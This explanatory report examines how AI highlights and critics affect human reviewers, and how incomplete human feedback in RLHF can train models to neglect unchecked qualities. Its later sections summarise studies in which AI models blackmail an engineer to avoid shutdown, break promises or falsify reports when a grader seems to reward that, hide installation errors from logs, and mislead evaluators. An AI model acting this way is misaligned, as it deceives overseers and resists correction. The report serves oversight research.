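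Bedi and colleagues report a larger improvement, from 50.4% to 79.0%, on what they call assisted coverage. This measure counts an omission as covered if either the clinician or the software marked it, even if the clinician ignored the software's flag. When an AI model checked the edited summaries, clinicians had reduced omissions by similar amounts with and without flags. The flags showed clinicians more omissions, but there is no sign yet that they made patients' summaries more complete.

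Translators also left many marked errors unedited. The uncertainty highlights covered all 13 planted errors in both languages, but translators edited only 60% of them. In one abstract, "No significant differences were found" had become "Significant differences were found". Both kinds of highlight marked this error. Three of the six translators with the trained model's highlights edited it, as did two of the six with the uncertainty highlights and three of the six with no highlights.

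A highlight shows where to look but not what is wrong. The highlighted Dutch sentence is grammatical and plausible, so a translator still has to compare it with the English to notice the missing "not". Most highlights also marked text that had nothing wrong with it. Translators working without highlights changed only 11% to 28% of the text that the various highlights would have covered. That range understates how many highlighted words needed attention, since correcting a word's ending changes only a few of its letters, but translators understandably didn't take every highlight seriously.

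The results are much less encouraging for natural errors than for planted ones. Other translators marked the errors left in a sample of 148 segments.

| Major errors left, average per version | Italian | Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited machine translation | 55 | 39 |
| Edited without highlights | 19 | 24 |
| Edited with earlier translators' highlights | 6 | 32 |
| Edited with the trained model's highlights | 28 | 30 |
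| Edited with uncertainty highlights | 42 | 18 |

In Italian, the highlights based on earlier translators' edits seem to have helped a lot, while translators with either kind of automatic highlight left more major errors than those with none. In Dutch, translators with the uncertainty highlights did best, and those with the other two kinds did worse than those with no highlights. With three translators per condition, differences in skill could easily produce this pattern. Most of the translators said the highlights had not helped them find errors they would otherwise have missed. Their answers fit the results for natural errors better than the results for planted errors.

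None of these aids clearly saved time. Highlights did not make translators consistently faster, and the clinicians took about 11 minutes per review with or without flags. Programmers averaged 56 minutes with GPT-4's review and 42 without it, although that difference could be due to chance. Reviewers have to read and check whatever an aid points out, which takes time even when the aid is correct.

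### What happens to unmarked errors

Programmers who started from GPT-4's review tended to comment on the same places as each other. They commented on 371 different lines of code across 24 reviews, compared with 484 across 24 reviews when they worked from scratch, even though each review covered about as many lines either way. They may have read the lines they didn't comment on and found nothing to say about them.

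Participants given GPT-4's review didn't find more of the planted issues either. The median was 50% with or without the review, although it listed 42% of these issues on average. Participants kept 89% of everything GPT-4 had listed. If they kept the same share of the planted issues on its list, they got about 37 of every 100 planted issues from the list and found only 13 of the 58 that weren't on it (22%) themselves.

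The unlisted issues may have been harder for people as well as for GPT-4. But the totals in the two conditions were equal, so assisted reviewers could have matched unaided reviewers on the unlisted issues only if the unaided reviewers found 89% of the listed ones. That seems unlikely, since they found half of the issues overall. The calculation is rough because it mixes a median with averages, and the experiment was small. Its statistical model estimates that GPT-4's review did not change the odds of finding a planted issue, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about half the odds to about twice.

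Reviewers reported more issues in total with GPT-4's help, an average of 11.8 rather than 7.7, but most of the additions were minor. Two developers outside the experiment rated the issues' severity from 1 to 3. The planted issues averaged 2.2, other issues that unaided reviewers found averaged 1.8, and GPT-4's other issues averaged 1.6. One of the severe bugs GPT-4 missed was in a number-conversion program that used base 8 instead of base 16 for hexadecimal. Reviewers were no better at finding the severe issues with GPT-4's help, so a manager who only counted comments would overestimate how much it had helped.

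Reviewers responded differently to the ideal review, which listed only the planted issues, an average of four per program. They kept nearly all of these and added between five and six of their own, about as many as people working from scratch found beyond the planted ones. GPT-4's list averaged nearly nine issues, many of them trivial. A short list of serious problems might leave reviewers more willing to look for others, though the experiment didn't vary the list's length separately from its quality.

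Clinicians also seem to have kept searching for omissions the software hadn't flagged. The flags covered 56.7% of the omissions, and the clinicians found another 22.3% themselves, about half of the unflagged ones. They found about half of all omissions when working without flags, so there was no apparent drop in how well they searched. This may be because Bedi and colleagues had explicitly asked them to search the source for missing content. A physician who only has to approve a summary might stop after dealing with the flags. Only three clinicians took part, and all of them knew they were in a study.

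The translation study has too few unmarked errors to settle the question. The trained model missed three of the planted errors in both languages, and translators edited 36% of these with its highlights and 39% without them. These averages combine opposite results. All six translators without highlights edited a passage containing added content, but only three of the six with the model's highlights did.

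Highlights seem to have had the opposite effect on two wrong acronyms in another segment. In Dutch, the earlier translators' highlights marked only one of them. No translator without highlights edited either acronym, but translators with these highlights edited each at a rate of 58%. Presumably they checked the marked acronym and noticed the other one nearby. A highlight may therefore help translators find unmarked errors in the same sentence but draw their attention away from more distant ones.

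Sarti and colleagues also measured how much unmarked text translators changed. In Italian, translators with highlights changed 5% to 18% of it, depending on the type of text and highlight, while translators without highlights changed 2% to 7% of the same passages. Highlights seemed to have the opposite effect in Dutch, where translators with highlights changed 5% to 11% and those without changed 8% to 17%.

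A single translator could account for the Dutch figures, so they are weak evidence that highlights make people neglect the rest of the text. This translator, who had no highlights, changed 32% of the text in the social media posts, while the other two in that group changed 7% and 18%. Without that translator, the group's average would be about 12%, which is within the 10% to 13% range of the groups with highlights. The amount of editing is also a poor measure of errors found, as the edits to clinical notes showed.

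### Real bugs and invented ones

Unlike a highlight, a critique describes the suspected error as well as marking where it is. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) began OpenAI's work on AI critics with *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*. They reasoned that a person can confirm a specific flaw more easily than find it. If so, critic models could be a tool for scalable oversight.

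"Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators" asked people to criticise short summaries of stories and articles, reading only as much of the original as they needed. The writers of some summaries had deliberately included a subtle flaw. People found this flaw 27% of the time on their own and 45% of the time when they also saw eight critiques from a model. The writers judged 73% of the unaided critiques valid and 71% of the assisted ones, so people were not simply accepting bad critiques from the model. Most of the model's critiques concerned something the summary had left out, which suggests that a critic with access to the source can help reviewers find omissions.

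The models in the experiment could sometimes detect that an answer was flawed without being able to identify the flaw, which gives a reviewer little to act on. Saunders and colleagues saw no clear sign that this gap narrowed in larger models.

McAleese and colleagues applied the idea to code with CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, and tested it on planted and natural bugs. Contractors planted bugs in ChatGPT's code and tried to make sure that an AI critic missed each one in at least one of three attempts. CriticGPT still caught substantially more of these bugs than other contractors did, even though those reviewers could run the code and spent about 50 minutes on each example. This seems to be mainly because they wrote short reviews with few comments.

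The researchers compared three groups on natural bugs: contractors alone, CriticGPT alone, and teams in which a contractor started from CriticGPT's critique. The teams' critiques were much more comprehensive than those of contractors alone, but no more comprehensive than CriticGPT's. The teams invented fewer bugs and raised fewer trivial objections than CriticGPT, though more than contractors alone. Contractors in the teams often deleted one of CriticGPT's comments but less often added their own, so they mostly filtered its critique. The paper doesn't report separately how many bugs these contractors found that CriticGPT had missed.

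The researchers also chose these natural bugs from programs in which a person had already found a clear problem. The comparison therefore shows that critics help reviewers report bugs that people can find, but not how much critics help with natural bugs that people usually miss.

One of the paper's examples shows the trade-off between catching real problems and inventing false ones. ChatGPT had to write a function that opens files only if they are inside a directory called `/safedir`. Its code checked whether the file's full path began with `/safedir`, which would also let someone open a file in `/safedir-private`. CriticGPT found this security flaw, but it also objected that the function opened files only for reading, though nobody had asked for write access. A contractor has to recognise that the first comment matters and the second probably doesn't.

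OpenAI could adjust the balance between catching real bugs and inventing false ones. For each program, the researchers generated 28 candidate critiques, scored each on quality, added a bonus for each passage it criticised, and chose the one with the highest total. A larger bonus produced longer critiques, which caught more real bugs but also contained more invented ones. At the same comprehensiveness, the teams invented fewer bugs than the model alone did with any setting of the bonus. The researchers did not know which balance would be best for training a model.

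They also ran a critic on answers that a first human rater had called flawless. When the critic raised a problem, they showed the answer and the critique to another person, who agreed in 24% of cases that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, second raters lowered the ratings of "flawless" answers by a similar amount only 6% of the time. Part of the difference arises because the critic selected suspicious answers, but people would probably not have rechecked most of these answers without it.

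Critics made no significant difference in a harder test, where contractors had 20 minutes to decide which of two solutions to a programming competition problem was correct. The contractors could not run the code. Critics often missed the bug in the wrong solution, so their comments gave the contractors little help.

### When the losses outweigh the gains

Whether highlights help overall depends on how many errors they cover. Take a batch of 100 errors, with the following invented numbers. Reviewers without highlights catch 50% of all errors. With highlights, they catch 80% of the marked errors but only 30% of the unmarked ones. If the software marks a share *c* of the errors, the overall detection rate is:

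$$0.8c + 0.3(1-c) = 0.3 + 0.5c$$

This equals the original 50% when *c* is 0.4. If the software marks fewer than 40% of the errors, reviewers catch fewer errors with it than without it.

| Share of errors marked | Marked errors caught | Unmarked errors caught | Total caught out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 16 | 24 | 40 |
| 40% | 32 | 18 | 50 |
| 60% | 48 | 12 | 60 |
| 90% | 72 | 3 | 75 |

The break-even coverage is the loss on unmarked errors divided by the sum of the gain and the loss. Here it is 20 / (30 + 20), or 40%. In the code review experiment, GPT-4's list covered 42% of the planted issues and the net effect was close to zero, so the ratio of gains to losses there may also have been roughly 3 to 2.

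The calculation assumes that marked and unmarked errors are equally easy for unaided reviewers to find. But the software may mostly mark errors that people would notice anyway. If unaided reviewers already catch 70% of the errors it marks, highlights raise that rate by only 10 points. If highlights still lower the catch rate for unmarked errors by 20 points, the software would have to mark 67% of all errors to break even.

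Unmarked errors may also be more serious. If each does twice the harm of a marked error, the break-even coverage in the original example rises from 40% to 57%.

Even when the software highlights 90 of 100 errors, a higher overall detection rate can hide a drop in detection of one kind of error. Suppose the ten unmarked errors are all of a kind the software can't recognise, such as a missing question in a reply to a patient. Highlights would raise reviewers' overall detection rate from 50% to 75%, but reviewers would catch three of those ten errors instead of five. If they checked only the highlights, they would miss all ten and still catch 72% of errors overall.

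Developers can usually raise coverage by marking more of the draft or its source, but this creates more work and more false alarms. In Bedi and colleagues' larger tests, the software caught about 89% of omissions by flagging 29% of the sentences in visit transcripts and 62% in hospital records. Flagging 62% of a hospital record saves so little reading that a clinician might as well read all of it.

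### What later experiments found about human judges

Since 2024, researchers have tested several other ways of giving human judges advice from AI. Most of these experiments gave judges answers or evidence instead of critiques, so the results apply only indirectly to critics. But they separate cases where the AI was right from cases where it was wrong.

The largest study, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions. Many of the questions resembled oversight work, such as spotting a deceptive answer or an unsafe plan by an AI agent. In one form of assistance, people saw up to three candidate answers from Anthropic's Sonnet, each with a short reason. In another, Google's Gemini split the question into smaller ones and answered those it was confident about. The researchers took the most common answer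 from three people as the human verdict.

| Human accuracy | Unaided | With assistance |
|---|---|---|
| All questions, Sonnet's candidate answers | 62.5% | 61.7% |
| All questions, Gemini's smaller questions | 62.5% | 64.5% |
| Questions Sonnet got wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% |
| Questions Gemini got wrong | 36.2% | 21.8% |

Assisted judges did better on the questions that the AI got right, by 7.3 points with Sonnet and 11.5 with Gemini, but they were right much less often where the AI was wrong, so overall accuracy hardly changed. The losses matter because a human check is most useful where the AI is wrong. Assisted judges also approved more unsafe plans. On one set of detailed unsafe plans, accuracy fell from 89.7% to 81.2% with Sonnet's help and 84.9% with Gemini's. The study compared groups and did not establish that the assistance caused these differences.

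Showing people alternatives did little to protect them from Sonnet's mistakes. The candidates appeared in random order, without any sign of which one Sonnet preferred. On two of the datasets, when Sonnet's first choice was wrong but another candidate was right, people who picked from the list chose the right one only 11% and 16% of the time, which is worse than picking at random. Sonnet's wrong answers may have been more persuasive than its correct ones on these questions.

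*Confirmation bias* (2025) reports a similar difficulty from two studies of oversight methods. It concludes that it is hard to meaningfully help judges who have seen output from an AI they know is usually, but not always, correct.

Shared advice may also make judges agree more than they should. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) describes a tiny feasibility study in which four people rated a conference paper based on the same AI critique. They gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6, while the original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. With only one paper rated, the study can't show whether the critique caused the agreement or which ratings were better. But if judges agree because they have read the same critique, their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

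The most promising results come from *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study of fact-checking. An AI model with a search engine judged whether 1,918 sentences written by Gemini were accurate, and got 87.7% right. The most common verdict among unaided people was right for 80.6% of the same sentences. But on the 280 sentences where the model was least confident, people got 71.3% right and the model 60.5%. Using people's verdicts for those sentences and the model's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

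Jain and colleagues then tried ten forms of assistance on the difficult sentences. When people saw the model's verdict, explanation and confidence, they relied on the model too much. When they saw only the search results and quotations it had found, they did better where the model was right and no worse where it was wrong. With this help, overall accuracy reached 91.3%. People who see only the evidence have to reach their own verdict and can't simply accept the model's.

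A reviewer could also make their own judgement before seeing any advice. Tufano and colleagues recommend showing an automated code review only after the person has submitted their own, but their experiment didn't test this. This order would at least keep the software from influencing the reviewer's first search, but the reviewer would lose any time the software might have saved.

In the fact-checking study, the search results and quotations stopped helping as people gained practice and grew more accurate on their own. The forms of assistance that pushed people towards a verdict made them less accurate than they would have been without help.

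## Training a model on feedback that covers only some dimensions

When a reviewer misses an error in a finished draft, the damage is usually limited to that draft and whatever people copy from it. If a developer also trains the model on reviewers' judgements, the errors reviewers miss can affect every draft it writes afterwards.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), human raters compare a model's outputs and choose the better ones. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict their choices, then adjusts the first model so that the reward model scores its outputs highly. Only errors that raters notice lower the score.

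In the invented batch from the start of this report, reviewers caught 90% of fluency errors and 30% of omissions. If a draft loses one point for each error the reviewers catch, a fluency error lowers the score by 0.9 points on average and an omission lowers it by 0.3. A change to the model that removes one fluency error per draft and adds two omissions therefore raises the average score by 0.3 points, even though each draft now has one more error. Training will tend to keep that change, even if the model has no information about the reviewers.

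### Paying for what can be measured

Economists studied the same problem in employment contracts long before RLHF existed. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) opens with a dispute over paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics expected them to drill the tested skills and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing. One geography teacher in South Carolina had even given students the answers to a statewide test to improve her own rating.

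A bonus affects how hard people work and, if they have several tasks, how they divide their time among them. Holmstrom and Milgrom illustrate this with a contractor working on someone's home. The homeowner can measure whether the contractor finishes on time, but not courtesy, attention to detail or helpful advice.

Their result depends on four main assumptions. The contractor can move effort freely between the measured and unmeasured parts of the job, and cares only about the total effort. The contractor is willing to do a certain amount of work without a bonus. The job is worthless to the homeowner if the contractor neglects the unmeasured part entirely. The contract consists of a fixed fee plus a bonus proportional to measured performance.

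Under these assumptions, the best bonus is zero. With even a small bonus, an hour spent finishing sooner pays more than an hour spent working carefully, so the contractor puts all their effort into speed and the job becomes worthless. With a fixed fee, the contractor has no reason to prefer one part of the job to the other and is willing to divide the time as the homeowner asks.

A bonus can still be worthwhile when the unmeasured work is less critical. It should be smaller if effort on one task makes the other harder for the worker, and larger if it makes the other easier. Holmstrom and Milgrom also find that employers should put the easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in another. A developer could try something similar by training one model to polish notes and another to look for missing facts.

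The comparison with AI is loose. A language model doesn't get tired, and the closest equivalent of a fixed fee is to leave the incomplete feedback out of training, which preserves the model's existing habits, good or bad. But models do face trade-offs between tasks. A clinical note can't be both very short and very complete, and when a model can do only a limited amount of reasoning, using more of it on wording leaves less for checking the transcript. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) develops the parallel and argues that incomplete rewards are a fundamental problem, not just a result of poor engineering.

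### Rewards that leave out something people value

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove a related result about AI systems. In their model, a person values several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one attribute means less of another. The AI system's reward counts only some of the attributes, and the system keeps changing the world to increase that reward.

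If the system settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the reward will be at its lowest possible level. If one were still above its minimum, the system could reduce it slightly, use the freed resources to increase an attribute included in the reward, and score higher, so it wouldn't have settled yet.

This may be harmless if the lowest level is tolerable. The paper's main theorem gives the conditions under which the person's losses have no limit. Roughly, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, and at least one missing attribute must be able to fall low enough. If both conditions hold, then however bad an outcome the person names, the system will eventually produce a worse one.

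The example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Each is given a number, and the true value is the sum of the four. The squares of the four numbers can add up to at most 100. The designers reward only revenue, which is easy to measure, and engagement quality, which is harder to measure. They leave out diversity, though it is about as hard to measure as engagement quality, and well-being, which is extremely hard to measure. The table shows one possible path, with an invented starting point and a minimum of zero for each attribute.

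| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Reward | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 18 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Up to the middle row, the incomplete reward and the true value both rise. After that, the reward keeps rising while the true value falls below where it started. Designers who stopped partway would keep the gain, but they couldn't tell from the reward alone when to stop.

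The theorem is about optimisation that continues indefinitely, but real training runs end. It therefore predicts the direction in which models will change more reliably than how far a particular model will go.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the problem disappears if the system holds constant the attributes missing from the reward, because any gain in reward is then a real gain. But somebody has to know what those attributes are and how to tell whether they have changed. Under further assumptions, it also helps to change which attributes the reward covers as the system works.

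### A worked example

How much quality is lost depends on how much weight the feedback gives to the neglected dimension. Suppose a model has one unit of effort to divide between a checked dimension, such as fluency, and a neglected one, such as completeness. It spends *a* on the first and *u* on the second, so a + u = 1. The two dimensions matter equally, and each further bit of effort on either achieves less than the last:

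$$\text{true value} = \sqrt{a} + \sqrt{u}$$

Raters' judgements only partly reflect the neglected dimension, so it has a weight *w* between 0 and 1 in the reward:

$$\text{reward} = \sqrt{a} + w\sqrt{u}$$

The reward is highest when moving a little effort from one dimension to the other no longer increases it. This happens when 1/(2√a) = w/(2√u), or √u = w√a. Since the two efforts add up to 1:

$$u = \frac{w^2}{1+w^2} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \text{true value} = \frac{1+w}{\sqrt{1+w^2}}$$

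| Weight *w* | Effort on neglected dimension | Checked quality, √a | Neglected quality, √u | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1.41 |
| 0.3 | 0.083 | 0.96 | 0.29 | 1.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

When the weight falls from 1 to 0.3, the true value drops by only 12%, but the quality of the neglected dimension drops by 59%. The quality of the checked dimension rises by 35%. A developer who measures only fluency would conclude that the incomplete feedback had produced the better model.

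The example leaves out several things that could make the loss larger or smaller. It assumes that a strong dimension can make up for a weak one, but beautiful writing doesn't make up for leaving a fatal allergy out of a note. If the true value were 2√(au), a draft with no quality on one dimension would be worthless, as in the contractor's case. With the same reward, the true value would be 1 at a weight of 1, 0.55 at a weight of 0.3, and 0 at a weight of 0.

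The example also assumes that training finds the exact maximum of the reward. Real training is noisier and may stop earlier, so the shift in effort could be smaller. The example further assumes that total effort is fixed and that work on one dimension never helps the other, which rules out the most important reply to the argument. It also keeps the weight the same whatever the model does, while real models may be able to change how much raters notice.

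### Raters who see only part of what happened

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) analyses feedback from raters who can't see everything the model did. Its raters use the available evidence to judge what probably happened, then usually prefer the output that seems more valuable on that basis. Ordinary RLHF treats these preferences as if the raters had seen everything, so it trains the model to do what looks best to them.

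In one of the paper's examples, an AI agent installs software and the rater reads a log of the result. The agent can install it in a way that keeps error messages out of the log. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the installation works half the time. A success is worth 6 points, not trying is worth 0, a failure with a visible error is worth −4, and a hidden failure is worth −6 because the user discovers it later.

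The log doesn't mention the installation if the agent either hid a failure or decided not to try. If the rater thinks there is a 20% chance that the agent hid a failure and an 80% chance that it never tried, the rater values such a log at −1.2 points.

| What the agent does | True average value | Average value to the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Installs and shows errors | 1 | 1 |
| Installs and hides errors | 0 | 2.4 |
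| Doesn't try | 0 | −1.2 |

Training on this rater's feedback favours hiding errors, although showing them is better for the user. With these numbers, showing errors scores higher only if the rater thinks there is more than a two-thirds chance of a hidden failure when the log shows no errors.

Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, where the model gets higher ratings while raters overestimate its work by more. "Deceptive" describes the effect on raters and doesn't imply that the model intends to mislead them. They call the opposite problem overjustification, which arises when raters are too suspicious. In a second example, a successful installation normally leaves no message, and the rater suspects that the agent skipped it. The agent learns to print a long log to prove it did the work, though the user would rather not have the log. Similarly, a scribe trained on ratings from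 physicians who worry about omissions might learn to fill its notes with normal findings that nobody needs.

The paper proves that when training on such feedback produces behaviour that looks best to raters but isn't the best available, at least one of these problems must occur relative to optimal behaviour that looks worse to them. The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same evidence, that the developer has unlimited comparisons, and that raters follow the model of belief and preference described above. Real raters are less consistent, and Lang and colleagues expect the problems to be at least as bad in practice.

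Developers could instead take account of what raters can see and what they are likely to believe about the rest. In four small simulations, ordinary RLHF never found the best behaviour, while a version given the raters' beliefs found it in three, one of which the researchers attribute to luck. Developers wouldn't normally know those beliefs so precisely, and even perfect knowledge of them may not be enough. For example, a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent was set to hide errors, so no number of comparisons will show how raters would value the two cases separately.

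### Confident text and missed errors

Raters may also overlook errors that they could have checked for. In the first experiment in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023), one group of crowdworkers scored 900 texts for overall quality and another group looked for ten types of error. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall score most. Factual errors and misrepresentations of the request lowered it much less. The scorers may have missed those errors, or they may have found a small factual mistake less annoying than a refusal.

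The second experiment gives a clearer sign of missed errors. The researchers instructed language models to write in different tones. They asked crowdworkers, who weren't told about the tones, to mark factual errors and to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers also checked a subset of the texts themselves.

| Tone | Texts with a factual error, according to crowdworkers | According to the researchers |
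|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

(The published table labels the cautious row "Assertive", but the text makes clear which is which.)

Crowdworkers reported the fewest errors in the assertive texts, where the researchers found the most. The error rate they reported was more than half the researchers' rate for cautious texts but less than a tenth of it for assertive ones. These ratios aren't detection rates, because the crowdworkers marked more texts than the researchers did and may have flagged some correct statements. The researchers checked only about 60 texts per tone, so the assertive texts may not have contained more errors than the cautious ones. But the growing gap between the two groups' rates is hard to explain unless tone affected what crowdworkers noticed or how carefully they looked.

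A confident tone may therefore raise a model's reward even if it adds no errors, much as fluent machine translation may hide errors from post-editors. In the worked example, the model could then lower *w* by changing its style. Crowdworkers also gave higher overall scores to texts they found more assertive (a correlation of 0.68), though this may be because good answers sound more confident.

It is less certain whether RLHF makes models more assertive. Hosking and colleagues found that Llama 2, which Meta had trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than other models at the same level of perceived quality. But the models differed in many other ways, and the researchers call this evidence preliminary. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) tests the effect of training more directly, and finds that evaluators approved a model's wrong answers more often after RLHF.

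### Models that respond to what they think is graded

Nothing described so far requires the model to be aware of its raters. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models also change their behaviour according to what they believe is rewarded. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, used versions saved at different stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3. The run rewarded capabilities and included no safety training, so the results don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released.

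They trained two copies of each version on invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy learned that an automated grader rewards finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other learned the reverse. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor never to use a certain file-editing tool, but it could complete a coding task only by breaking that promise.

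| Version of o3 | Broke promise, told that grader rewards finishing | Broke promise, told that grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The grader's supposed preference made a difference of 16 percentage points early in training and 78 points late. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports to regulators, showed the same pattern. The researchers also tried harmless preferences, such as single or double quotation marks in code. Across 14 coding tests, later versions of the model sided with the grader more strongly on average, but their choices between other authorities, such as users and leadership, changed little. The rise was clear in two of the four main tests, and results were mixed in the other two.

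This matters for partial review because a model might behave well on a checked dimension only while it expects somebody to check it. A model that is honest because it thinks the grader rewards honesty may become dishonest if it learns otherwise. However, the experiment changed what the model believed the grader wanted, not how much of the work the grader checked, so it doesn't show that late versions of o3 write worse code on dimensions that nobody reviews.

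The evidence also comes from one training run and mostly from short coding tasks. The invented documents may have changed the models in unintended ways. For example, both sets of documents made the early version break fewer promises than before, perhaps because they repeatedly mentioned honesty. Højmark and colleagues found no alternative that adequately explained the grader's growing influence in the coding-style tests, but other training runs could turn out differently.

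### Whether unchecked qualities improve too

The strongest objection to the multitask argument is that checked and unchecked qualities often don't compete. A scribe that understands a conversation better should write a clearer note and also leave out fewer facts, so raters who reward only clarity might be rewarding understanding without knowing it. Holmstrom and Milgrom allow for this in their general model. If teaching basic skills makes it easier to teach higher-level thinking, schools should reward test scores more strongly, even though the tests measure only basic skills.

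In Yamada's comparison, Google's neural translation system was more fluent than its predecessor and made fewer major errors. But the two were different kinds of system, so the result isn't evidence that rewarding fluency improves accuracy.

In the worked example, growth in total effort can represent general improvement. With a weight of 0.3, a 29% increase in effort restores the true value to 1.41, the level balanced feedback achieves with one unit of effort. But the neglected dimension gets only about a twelfth of the effort, so the total has to grow sixfold before that dimension's quality returns to 0.71. Each new model can improve on the neglected dimension while the gap between it and the checked dimension widens. If the weight is zero, extra effort doesn't help the neglected dimension at all, unless work on the checked dimension happens to improve it.

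*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence on how far training carries over to things it didn't cover. Earlier tests placed AI models in fictional dilemmas where, for example, they could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down, and Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes did. Nearly all of their safety training was ordinary chat, without the software tools the models could use in the dilemmas. The researchers now think the failure arose largely because that training didn't teach the models how to behave in such situations.

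They then gave Claude Sonnet 4 several kinds of additional training and measured how often it misbehaved in three such dilemmas.

| Additional training | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 examples of resisting similar temptations | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the response also explains its ethical reasoning | 3% |
| Thoughtful advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 1% or less |

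The first kind of example closely resembled the test and always showed the right behaviour, but had only a modest effect. Adding reasons worked much better. The advice examples looked least like the test, because the user faced the dilemma and the model only had to discuss it. They needed only about one twenty-eighth as much text to match the best result from examples that resembled the test.

Training on examples that resembled the dilemmas reduced misbehaviour in them but not in separate automated audits, while the model trained on advice did best in an older version of those audits. A developer who looked only at the dilemmas would have thought both methods had solved the problem. The quality of the advice also mattered. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each response to fit Anthropic's statement of its values, misbehaviour in the dilemmas rose to 19%.

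These results partly support the objection, because good behaviour can carry over to situations that training never covered. But Kutasov and colleagues studied new situations, not a neglected dimension of the same work, and they wrote their examples with great care. Raters who prefer a smooth note because they haven't noticed that an allergy is missing give the model a worse example. The researchers also don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to exploit flawed rewards when its training environment encourages this.

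The objection is weakest when the two qualities compete directly, as brevity and completeness do. When physicians in Seoul edited AI-drafted discharge notes, the notes became more concise and slightly less complete. If raters reward short notes and overlook most omissions, a model that understands the visit better could still score well by leaving things out. It might choose less important facts to omit, which would be an improvement, but the ratings would do little to ensure that.

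Developers could test the effect of partial feedback on an AI scribe. They could train one copy on ratings from physicians who have the recording of each visit, and another on ratings of the same notes from physicians who don't. Independent reviewers would then check new notes from both copies and the original model against recordings of the visits. If both copies left out fewer facts than the original, training would have improved completeness even when raters couldn't check it. If the copy whose raters had no recordings wrote smoother notes but left out more facts than the original, the feedback would have caused a problem those raters couldn't see.

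## Planted errors, second reviewers and rotating checks

An organisation can learn what reviewers miss with less work than checking every draft fully against its source. It can plant errors and count how many of them reviewers find, or compare what two reviewers find in the same draft. It can also change which dimension reviewers check from one draft to the next, so that no dimension goes unchecked for long.

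### Estimating natural errors from planted ones

In 1972, Mills proposed planting errors in software, according to *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001). Suppose an editor plants 20 errors in a batch of translations, and reviewers find 12 of them, or 60%, along with 30 natural errors. If they also found 60% of the natural errors, the batch had 30 / 0.6 = 50 natural errors, and 20 of those remain.

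The estimate assumes that planted and natural errors are equally hard to find. If the reviewers find only 40% of natural errors, the batch had 75 and 45 remain, but the counts would be the same. Briand and colleagues cite an argument by Musa and others that planted defects are much easier to find than natural ones. If so, the method underestimates how many errors remain.

With only 20 planted errors, chance also affects the estimate. If 12 of the 20 are caught, the Wilson formula gives a range of 39% to 78% for the detection rate, which puts the total number of natural errors anywhere from 38 to 78.

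Pooling different kinds of error can also distort the result. In this invented example, the editor planted ten fluency errors and ten omissions:

| Kind of error | Planted errors found | Natural errors found | Estimated natural total | Estimated left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency | 9 of 10 | 18 | 20 | 2 |
| Omission | 3 of 10 | 12 | 40 | 28 |
| Both, pooled | 12 of 20 | 30 | 50 | 20 |

Estimating each kind separately gives a total of 60 and shows that nearly all of the remaining errors are omissions. The editor needs more than ten planted errors of each kind to do this well, because ten give very rough detection rates. Somebody also has to write the planted errors, keep a list and remove every one before the work goes out. Missing one is a serious risk with live medical records, where a planted allergy could reach a patient's chart.

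### What eleven AI reviewers missed

The psychology-paper benchmark shows how much the choice of planted errors matters. Litvak's first errors were so basic that AI models quickly found them. To make the test harder, he deleted text as well as altering it. For example, he removed a statistical transformation that one paper's meta-analysis required, and a sentence explaining how another paper had calculated its main measure. The best system caught 71 of the 100 errors in the final set.

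Together, the eleven systems caught 93 of the 100 errors. Different models evidently caught different errors, while running the same model three times found no additional ones. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions. In one case, Litvak had deleted a paper's statements about preregistration and about having reported all measures and exclusions. A careful reviewer would ask whether the researchers had measured anything they didn't report, but no system flagged the missing statements.

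If all 100 errors had been equally hard to catch and the systems had missed them independently, the chance of all eleven missing a given error would have been about 1 in 6,500, far below the actual rate of 7 in 100. Some errors were much harder than others, and several of the systems were versions of the same model, so they probably shared weaknesses.

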